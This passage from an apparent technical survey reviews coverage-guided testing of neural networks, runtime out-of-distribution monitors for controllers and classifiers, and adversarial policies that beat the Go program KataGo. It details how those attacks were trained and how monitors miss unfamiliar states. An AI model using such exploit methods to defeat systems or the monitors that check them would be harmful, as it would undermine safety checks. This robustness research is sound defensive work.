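One partial remedy is to record how far each state lies from the part of the space that the analyst kept. In the example, this distance is 4 instead of the usual 0.1 or so, so a partial mapping could return "unknown". This works less well as the analyst discards more directions. If an analyst drops 2,045 independent directions with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the usual distance is about 4.5. A shift of 1 along one of them, ten times its standard deviation, raises the distance only to about 4.6.

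DeepCruiser kept three of 2,048 components and does not report how much of the variance they explain. The 2019 experiments suggest that three were too few to distinguish some kinds of failure. Du and colleagues measured how much of the training region 100 ordinary recordings covered in an older version of DeepSpeech. They then added either 1,100 mildly distorted recordings or 1,100 adversarial ones, which took 12 days to make on four graphics processors.

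| Components kept (10 intervals each) | Ordinary recordings only | With distorted recordings | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 6 | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |

The adversarial recordings look no more unusual than the mildly distorted ones on the three-component grid, but they spread over many more boxes on the six-component grid. Some of this difference may come from the finer division, since training also visited 110 times as many boxes there.

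The same measurements bear on the claim that surprising behaviour lies mostly in unseen regimes. With three components, adding the adversarial recordings left boundary coverage at 0.0%, both within three steps of the training region and within six. The recogniser transcribed commands that nobody had spoken, yet on this grid its hidden states stayed almost entirely in boxes they had visited during training. This seems to count against the claim, but the hidden states may have left the familiar region along a direction that the projection discarded, as (0, 4) did. With six components and 20 intervals, three-step boundary coverage rose to 0.2%. This grid has 64 million boxes, so 0.2% of the boundary region could be thousands of boxes.

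### Guided and unguided search compared

Unlike DeepCruiser, the 2019 study compared guided testing with random testing, although on much smaller networks. Du and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to classify images of handwritten digits. They ran each method for six hours from the same 100 seed images and averaged the results of five runs. One of the methods was DeepTest, an earlier tool that tries to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible. They applied it to the recurrent networks by treating each step of the sequence as a separate layer.

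| Guidance | LSTM: transition coverage | LSTM: failures found | GRU: transition coverage | GRU: failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 53.4% | 87,596 | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Transition coverage | 96.4% | 41,614 | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| None (random testing) | 73.9% | 2,219 | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| Neuron coverage (DeepTest) | 26.2% | 300 | 21.3% | 244 |

Testing guided by state coverage found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. The difference between these ratios is a reason not to expect an improvement of any particular size on a third network.

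However, coverage predicted the number of failures poorly. Random testing followed many more of the known transitions than the search guided by state coverage, but found far fewer failures. The search guided by transition coverage followed nearly all the known transitions and found about half as many failures as the one guided by state coverage. The test set with the most failures ranked third out of four by transition coverage.

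The counts are also of distinct failing images rather than distinct faults. On the LSTM, state guidance found about 876 failures per seed, many of which are presumably near copies that fail for the same reason.

### Whether higher coverage means more faults found

The case for coverage comes from ordinary software, where tests cannot reveal a bug in a line of code that they never run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual argument that the more statements the tests run, the more likely they are to find a problem. Counting lines is little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of them. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. A standard test set of 10,000 digit images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the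 neurons in three networks, which left room for further tests to increase coverage. For recurrent networks, *RNN-Test* (2019) reports that coverage guidance finds diverse adversarial inputs, and that state coverage is a better guide than neuron coverage. The 2019 results on digits also support state coverage as the better guide.

One weakness of the analogy with code is that a single neuron contributes to the network's response to many inputs, so activating it once tests very little of what it does. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and notes that unusual behaviour could still be found after coverage reached 100%. The threshold for counting a neuron as covered partly explains why 25 inputs can do this in one experiment while 10,000 fall well short in another. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure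 for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined eight networks and found that the original test images covered 86% of neurons on average with a threshold of 0 and 1% with a threshold of 0.75.

A second criticism is that earlier experiments credited coverage with results that came from the search method. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples exist throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, so a search designed to find them will succeed almost anywhere, whatever coverage it reaches.

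Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether higher coverage goes with more errors. They added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over the neurons to two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image until the network misjudges it. Increasing the term's weight generally raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for networks that classify digits, classify objects or steer a car. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. The correlation was strongly positive in two of the 64 combinations and negative in 33. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

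One of their examples shows how coverage can rise while the tests get worse. They started with 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each kind, and altered them until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, so the altered test set covered a much narrower range of its outputs. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

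The falling success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that also has to pursue any second goal will usually do worse at the first. Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless", but they warn against making it the objective of test generation. Their result is compatible with the success of state guidance on the digit networks, where coverage only decided which variants to keep and did not influence how the program altered them. The two studies also measure different things, since one reports the share of failures in a set of fixed size and the other the total number found in six hours.

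Harel-Canada and colleagues also looked at images that DeepXplore and DeepTest had generated. Many were driving scenes that had turned completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles. A wrong angle on such an image would count as a failure, although no driver could work out the right one from it.

Yan and colleagues (2020) found that structural coverage, which counts the parts of a network that tests activate, complements non-structural coverage, and that each has practical uses.

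Newer criteria have tried to avoid thresholds and grids, but this creates a different problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage (NLC), a prominent criterion from 2023 that scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the same four tests score 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. In experiments, the order of the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. DeepCruiser's grid is cruder but doesn't have this problem, because a box stays covered once a test has visited it.

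The 2026 review also objects to how researchers judge such criteria. The study that introduced NLC assumed that a good criterion must score adversarial examples higher than ordinary test images. Kim and colleagues reply that a test set of only edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little, just as one bug-revealing test of an ordinary program runs less code than a full set of routine ones. Their objection also applies to the speech experiments, in which Du and colleagues treated a rise in coverage from adversarial recordings as a sign that their criteria worked.

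Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could help to guide a test generator, apart from its tendency to fall when tests are added. They also describe input domain coverage as strongly correlated with fault detection. This criterion ignores the neurons and uses an autoencoder to map the inputs onto a small set of features, then counts how many combinations of those features the tests include. Measuring coverage on the inputs (or on physical trajectories, for a vehicle) avoids the problem of discarded hidden directions. But the autoencoder also learns its features from a sample of inputs, and it may represent a kind of input missing from that sample as badly as the Breakout autoencoders represented the press of the fire button.

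## Learned controllers in closed loop: failure search and detection of unknown states

A controller works in a closed loop, where each output changes the next input. For example, a network's steering changes what its camera records, whereas a speech recogniser's transcript has no effect on the next sound it receives. The closed loop makes coverage gaps harder to search for, because a tester usually cannot put the system straight into an untried state and has to find a sequence of outside events that leads there.

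Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, used one state abstraction both to guide this search and to warn of danger while the system was running. They worked with nine neural controllers in simulations of three systems. Five were for adaptive cruise control, which sets a car's acceleration to hold a chosen speed while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Two had to keep an engine's ratio of air to fuel within 10% of a reference value, and two had to bring the concentration of a chemical in a reactor to a new level. Some of the controllers had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and others by imitating conventional controllers.

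### From simulated runs to transition probabilities

For each controller, Xie and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs with random inputs, such as different speeds of the car ahead. They reduced the recorded states to three principal components, as DeepCruiser did, and cut each component into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. They also rounded the controller's actions to whole numbers. The result is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities also depend on the chosen action. They estimated these probabilities by counting:

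*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = *N*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)

Here *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of recorded steps that began in cell *s* with action *a*, and *N*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the number of those that ended in cell *s′*. Suppose the runs contain 40 steps in which the car was in a certain cell and the controller chose an acceleration near zero. If the car stayed in that cell in 30 of them, moved to a closer cell in 8, and to a dangerously close one in 2, the estimates are 75%, 20% and 5%.

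Each cell also has a label, "safe" or "unsafe". This comes from the robustness of the recorded states, which is the signed margin by which a run meets a requirement. If the requirement is that a quantity *x* never exceeds a limit *c*, the robustness of a run is

min over *t* of (*c* − *x*(*t*))

With a limit of 60 km/h, a run that peaks at 57 has a robustness of 3, and one that peaks at 62 has a robustness of −2. A negative value means the run violated the requirement. If something must happen at least once within a given period, the robustness is the margin at the best moment instead of the worst. The main requirement for the cruise control is that the gap to the car ahead always exceeds a safe distance plus an allowance for braking. A cell is unsafe if the lowest robustness recorded in it is below a threshold.

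In 1,000 random runs per model, Xie and colleagues found that the labels matched the simulated states 86% of the time for the cruise control and over 99.9% for the other two systems. These figures, too, are averages over ordinary runs.

### A cell without counts

If no run entered a cell, both counts in the formula are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. The same happens in a visited cell if the controller never chose the given action there. Any risk the program reports in these cases comes from a default value, which Xie and colleagues do not specify.

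The choice of default can matter greatly. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 cells are unsafe, and the visited cell nearest to an empty cell has a 5% risk of leading to an unsafe cell in the next step.

| Default for the empty cell | Reported risk in the next step |
|---|---|
| Label it safe and add a loop to itself | 0% |
| Copy the nearest visited cell | 5% |
| Treat all 1,000 cells as equally likely to come next | 15% |
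| Treat it as unsafe | 100% |

None of these figures depends on how the car behaves in the empty cell. The first default is easy to adopt by accident, because an empty cell contains no recorded state with low robustness and the labelling rule therefore labels it safe. Programs that analyse such models often add a loop to any state without outgoing arrows. A program could avoid the problem by returning "unknown" whenever *N*(*s*, *a*) is zero. Estimates for cells with very few visits would still be unreliable, because a single recorded step gives a probability of 100% for wherever it led.

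Mosaic's refinement step measures how much the robustness of the recorded states varies within each cell. If the variation exceeds a threshold, it trains a support vector machine to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones and rebuilds the model from the same 20,000 runs. Refinement can therefore correct a cell that mixes safe and unsafe states, but it does not fill empty cells because it runs no new simulations. One of the cruise-control models had 1,507 states, and since the grid has only 1,000 cells, the additional states must have come from splitting.

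### Searching for violations with a model and a slope

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Robustness can guide the search because it measures how close a safe run came to failing. A hill-climbing program starts from a random input, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It repeats this until the robustness is negative or no small change lowers it.

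The search often gets stuck at a point where every small change makes the run safer, although a very different input would cause a violation. It can also reach a plateau, where small changes barely affect the robustness. In the lane-keeping example, the robustness is 0.9 metres minus the car's largest offset. As long as the controller estimates the lane well, a 1.9-second gap in the markings reduces the robustness hardly more than a half-second gap does. The robustness values therefore don't guide the search towards a two-second gap, which would freeze the wheel.

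Mosaic uses its model to choose new starting points for hill climbing. The program keeps a queue of input signals, random ones at first. It takes a signal from the front, simulates it, and generates variations by hill climbing. For each signal it simulates, it finds the cell the system reached five seconds into the run. If the model gives more than an 80% probability of entering an unsafe cell within ten steps from that cell, the program adds the signal to the back of the queue. It stops when it finds a run with negative robustness or reaches its limit.

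Every violation that Mosaic reports has occurred in the simulator, so errors in the model cannot produce false failures, but they can divert the search from real ones. If a signal leads to an empty cell and the default there is "safe", the signal never enters the queue, so the search tends to avoid the model's coverage gaps. Hill climbing may still reach a gap by chance, but the program does not add the new runs to the model.

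Xie and colleagues compared Mosaic with random testing, the established falsification tool Breach, and a variant of Mosaic that refills the queue at random instead of using the model. Each method had 30 attempts per controller. The table shows how many attempts found a violation of the main requirement. DDPG, SAC and TD3 are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Controller | Random testing | Breach | Mosaic without the model | Mosaic |
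|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Cruise control, imitation 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Cruise control, imitation 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Fuel control, imitation 1 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Fuel control, imitation 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Total out of 210 | 37 | 44 | 93 | 102 |

Mosaic succeeded more than twice as often as Breach, but so did the variant without the model. Most of the advantage must therefore come from how both versions organise hill climbing. The model helped considerably with the TD3 controller and seems to have hurt in two other cases. A difference of nine successes in 210 attempts could easily be due to chance.

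Xie and colleagues report that Mosaic did best in 13 of the 16 combinations of controller and requirement. The table leaves out the second cruise-control requirement, which allows the car to come too close if it recovers within five seconds. For three controllers, Mosaic's running times and simulation counts on that requirement are identical to the main-requirement figures for the variant without the model, which looks like a copying error.

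### Handing control to a fallback

During operation, Mosaic runs the same query on the model every five seconds. If the risk exceeds 80%, a conventional controller takes over from the neural one. Xie and colleagues measured the share of time that each system was safe and the share that it performed well. For the cruise control, performing well means driving close to the chosen speed.

| Controller | Safe, neural alone | Safe, with monitor | Performing well, neural alone | Performing well, with monitor |
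|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 98.8% | 98.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% |
| Cruise control, SAC | 93.0% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 85.4% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Cruise control, imitation 1 | 51.1% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 63.6% |
| Cruise control, imitation 2 | 53.1% | 97.3% | 81.6% | 69.2% |
| Fuel control, imitation 1 | 84.5% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 66.6% |
| Fuel control, imitation 2 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 60.4% |
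| Reactor, DDPG | 83.6% | 100% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Reactor, TD3 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

The largest gains in safety are weak evidence that the warnings were well timed, because the conventional cruise controller was probably driving for most of the run. On its own, that controller was safe 97.4% of the time and performed well 64.8% of the time, almost the same as the first imitation controller with the monitor. The result for TD3 is better evidence, because safety rose by seven percentage points and performance was higher than with either controller alone.

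For fuel control, the monitor made both measures worse. The conventional fuel controller was safe only 71.8% of the time, less than either neural controller, so handing control to it was a mistake even when the warning was accurate. With the second imitation controller, the combination was less safe than either controller alone. Xie and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for the warnings.

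Switching to the conventional controller can also create new gaps, because the 20,000 runs record the system under its neural controller. The conventional controller may take the car into cells that the neural one never entered, and the next query would then have no counts to use.

### Aiming simulations at sparse regions

*Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes a program that chooses simulations to fill empty regions, without needing the system's equations. The program first runs simulations with random inputs, groups similar runs, and keeps the most dissimilar ones from each group. It fits a model to these runs and picks a target state in a region with few visits. It then uses the model to plan inputs that should take the system there, and tries them in the simulator. It adds the new runs to its data, refits the model, and repeats. The model is linear in a large set of quantities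 computed from the state, so it can approximate nonlinear behaviour while keeping planning fast. After the last round, the program uses the final model to generate tests in the same way.

To measure coverage, Sheikhi and Bak place a bell curve of fixed width around each visited state and take the area under the outline of all the curves together:

*S* = ∫ over *B* of max over *y* of *N*(*b*; *P*(*y*), σ²) d*b*

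*P* maps a state *y* to the quantities the user wants to cover, *B* is the range of interest, and *N* is a bell curve of width σ centred on *P*(*y*). In the paper's example, where positions range from 0 to 100, visits at 20 and 60 score about 2.0. Adding a visit at 25 raises the score only to about 2.6, because it largely repeats the visit at 20. The program chooses targets by proposing random states and usually rejecting those where the outline is already high.

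The three simulated test systems were a simple car, an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, and an automatic transmission. Each method ran the same number of tests on a given system, and the scores are averages over ten repetitions. S-TaLiRo is another established falsification tool.

| System | Random testing | S-TaLiRo | Coverage Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 300 | 10 | 2,450 |
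| ACAS Xu | 2,300 | 64 | 5,500 |
| Automatic transmission | 190 | 360 | 490 |

The gains over random testing range from about 2.4 times for ACAS Xu to 8 times for the car. The comparison with S-TaLiRo is less fair. For the car, Sheikhi and Bak had S-TaLiRo search for violations of the requirement that neither coordinate is ever zero. The car starts at (0, 0), so the requirement as written is violated immediately, leaving nothing to search for. The requirement for ACAS Xu has the same flaw, which would explain why S-TaLiRo scored far below random testing on both systems.

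Only ACAS Xu contains a neural network, and the experiments measure coverage, not failures. The tests on digit classifiers showed that the test set with higher coverage does not always contain more failures.

A model fitted to known regions can also misdirect the search. If the program fitted a model to the fifty hours of motorway driving, the model would predict that the car always steers back towards the centre. To reach a target 0.85 metres out, the program might plan a sharper bend or a stronger side wind, and the controller would correct for each. Covering the camera for two seconds before a bend would work much better, but the longest interruption in the log is 0.8 seconds, so nothing in the data suggests that a two-second interruption changes the steering. The failed attempts are real runs and go into the next fit, but if they all end in familiar states, they provide little information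 about the missing regime. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which guides its search with a neural network or decision tree learned from traces, identifies building a faithful model as its main challenge.

Sheikhi and Bak reduce the problem by choosing targets that are neither too close to the data nor too far from it. They wrap each group of runs in its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. They draw targets from the space between these hulls and a rectangular box around all the data. This gave 27% to 72% more coverage than drawing from anywhere in the box. But the box ends at the most extreme values recorded so far. The largest offset in the motorway log is 0.6 metres, so the program could go further only by overshooting a target. The user's choice of quantities also limits the search. If *P* includes only offset and speed,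 a longer interruption in the markings adds no coverage unless it changes one of them.

### Warnings outside the recorded region

Some gaps remain after any search, so researchers also build monitors that check during operation whether a network has left its recorded region. Such a monitor makes the abstraction a partial mapping, which can return "unknown".

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor for image classifiers. To build it, they ran the trained network on its training images and recorded the outputs of neurons in layers near the end. For each class, they grouped the recorded vectors by k-means clustering and drew a box around each group, from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron in that group. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the neurons' outputs fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.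 If they do not, it replaces the classification with a warning.

In their small example with two neurons, the training images of one class produce the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new image with the vector (0.45, 0.60) to this class, the monitor issues a warning because 0.60 is above the second neuron's range. Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron. In their experiments, the monitor needed less than a millisecond per image.

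A vector outside every box for the predicted class differs from the recorded ones in at least one respect. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a vector inside a box may still be unfamiliar, because the box also contains combinations of values that no training image produced. False warnings mean that the boxes are too tight or the training data too sparse. Enlarging the boxes reduces false warnings but causes more unfamiliar images to go undetected. For a network trained on five of the ten handwritten digits, with the other five withheld, the false warnings stopped only after the boxes were enlarged by 9%.

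*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score, such as the number of recorded ranges that an image exceeds, so a user can set the threshold for a warning. The table shows the false-alarm rate of four versions of the score on familiar images when the threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. CIFAR and ImageNet are standard collections of photographs, and the number after each name is its number of categories (1K is 1,000).

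| Familiar images | False alarms, very different unfamiliar images | False alarms, similar unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18–20% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41–43% | 57–61% |
| ImageNet-200 | 22–34% | 57–64% |
| ImageNet-1K | 22–37% | 66–74% |

These rates are far too high for a moving vehicle, though other kinds of detector are not much better. In the hardest case, which used similar images on ImageNet-1K, the best competing detector that Yahiaoui and colleagues list still had a 60% false-alarm rate. False alarms are a bigger problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the false-alarm rate is 34%, the monitor raises about 340 false warnings for each correct one.

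A monitor can do much better in a narrow setting. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested monitors on a small vehicle that drove around a laboratory track, using a network to choose its path from camera images. Slight changes in daylight caused false alarms, so Cheng computed how far each neuron's output could move under small disturbances and widened the recorded ranges to match. False alarms fell from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, although Cheng gives no figure for this. At ten images a second, the improvement would mean one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but also raised few warnings of any kind.

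A monitor's success with one kind of unfamiliar input does not reliably predict its success with another. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for comparing monitors, ranked one of them best at detecting random noise and worst at detecting images with inverted colours.

### Errors in unseen patterns

Monitors sort ordinary inputs into seen and unseen, so they also provide evidence on whether surprises are more frequent in unseen regions. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which of a network's neurons are on. On traffic signs from the usual distribution, it warned about 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those, or 2.5% of all the images.

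Henzinger and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same collection of signs and measured error rates between 3% and 12%. If the monitored network had an overall error rate of 12%, its error rate on images without a warning would have been about 10%, still less than a fifth of the rate on images with one. This comparison is rough because the networks were trained separately. It supports a higher error rate for unseen patterns of activity, but many of these images may have been hard to classify because they were blurred or ambiguous, rather than because they put the network into a new regime.

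### Failures that develop over time

Checking one image at a time would not reveal the lane-keeping car's switch to "hold", because the motorway log already contains images without lines, from interruptions of up to 0.8 seconds, and their activations lie inside the boxes. Only the length of the interruption is new. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that checks on individual inputs and outputs do not fully capture closed-loop failures, which can result from several related errors during a run. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks for erratic changes in a robot's behaviour over time and also uses a vision-language model. Given only successful runs and a description of the task, it detected over 97% of unknown failures in a class of robot policies that generate actions by removing noise.

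Some changes appear only in the transitions between states. If black ice looks like a wet road, the camera network's activations may stay inside their boxes even though the car responds differently. A monitor that estimates how likely each new state is, given the previous state and action, could detect this. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no added advantage for such detection from comparing the likelihoods of forward and reverse transitions.

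False alarms also accumulate over a run. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which studies robot policies that take images and written instructions, therefore defines the false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which the monitor warns at any point. At Cheng's rate of 0.125% per image, a run of 1,000 images would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if the images were independent. The real chance is probably lower because successive images are similar. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays correct warnings.

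*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is meant to show that the system will stay safe. The monitor accumulates evidence that the function is not changing as it should, and warns when the evidence crosses a limit. If the certificate is sound, the probability of a false alarm during a run, however long it lasts, is at most a level chosen in advance. This does not guarantee that the monitor will catch every failure.

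### What an "unknown" warning gives an operator

An "unsafe" warning from Mosaic means that recorded runs from the same cell usually ended badly. An "unknown" warning means that there are no recorded runs from that cell, so the operator can't use it to predict what the system will do next or how dangerous it will be. It is still useful because the operator then knows to stop relying on the usual predictions, which the captain of the MD-88 could learn only from a blank display window.

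The operator also needs a safe response and enough time to use it. Cheng suggests reducing the vehicle's functions or driving more cautiously, and the 2026 work on transitions lists deferring to someone else, halting, or switching to a fallback controller. It also warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the monitor. In the lane-keeping example, the monitor reports "unknown" half a second before the car reaches the line. A driver could hardly take over in that time. An automatic fallback might, but not if it relies on the same camera to find the missing lines.

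Engineers can also use the warning after the run. The barrier-certificate monitor can store its trajectories as counterexamples for later refinement. A recording of the car drifting out of the bend would give the engineers their first trace of "hold".

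## Go programs and the positions found by an adversary

In a board game, the outside events a program faces are its opponent's moves, so researchers can search for failures by training an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo had learned from about 57 million games against itself. Neither they nor the researchers who followed up their work extracted a state machine from the program, but an abstraction built from its ordinary games could easily have missed the weakness that the trained opponent found.

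In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits KataGo is stronger than any human.

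### Training against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a strategy designed to make a particular opponent play badly. To train one, Wang and colleagues froze KataGo so it could not learn during the attack. Their program, the adversary, could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but could not access the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

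The adversary learned from its own moves in games against the frozen KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. It therefore planned against KataGo's likely replies, which were not always the best ones. It used 600 visits per move and, to save time, did not simulate KataGo's own search.

The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo, because it would have learned slowly if it lost every game. It moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold, and finally faced the strongest one with up to 131,072 visits.

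A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The first adversary induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost every game. But in some positions, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The rule prevented KataGo from doing so, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

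The main adversary trained against the patched program and used about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the share as 10% because its estimate of the compute used to train KataGo is higher.

### A ring that KataGo does not defend

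The main adversary begins by placing a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and the adversary lures it into connecting the surrounding stones in a closed ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. If it fills the ring's remaining liberties, it captures the whole ring at once, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has many chances to escape, for instance by capturing the few stones inside the ring. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the adversary began its outer wall at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. The expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

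The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it is not a practical defence. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

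The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness.

Other programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that almost never lose to people. These rates are low, but the adversary was still planning for KataGo's replies, and these opponents kept playing different moves.

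Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several programs.

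### Whether self-play lacked such positions

The usual explanation is that KataGo's training games rarely contained these rings. David Wu, its creator, says they are very uncommon in normal play. He suggests that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring this information circulates repeatedly, so the network counts the same liberties several times.

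Some evidence suggests that the ring itself causes the error, rather than the general strangeness of the adversary's play. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ only in the colour of one or two stones. The difference breaks the ring but leaves the best move and the likely winner unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Additional training on rings also helped. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary had won all 50 games against a similar network from before the change, but by May 2023 it won none of 400 against the latest network when that network used search.

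But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested scripted opponents that moved at random, played around the edge, followed a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. These games must also have looked unlike self-play, yet none of the scripts worked well once KataGo used even four visits. Go programs also make errors in common positions. Many misjudge ladders, long zigzag chases that are often the first tactic a beginner learns. KataGo avoids this problem because a separate, hand-written module gives its network the answer.

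Self-play could also have hidden the weakness even if rings were fairly common. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, neither side has much reason to attack one. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration. Counting the rings in KataGo's self-play games, and how often the other side attacked them, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such count.

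If the recorded games contained no rings, positions with rings would be unvisited states. If the games contained rings but opponents did not exploit them, an abstraction that grouped positions by KataGo's estimated chance of winning would merge positions with doomed rings with positions that really were won. More self-play by the same network might never separate them.

### Three attempted repairs

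Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The compute shares in the table include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that a new one was based on.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
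| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Same | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo with more attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

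The first defence was Wu's training on attack positions, which he had extended as online players found new kinds of ring. This training did not stop new ring attacks, and one adversary found a weakness that did not involve rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes this "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

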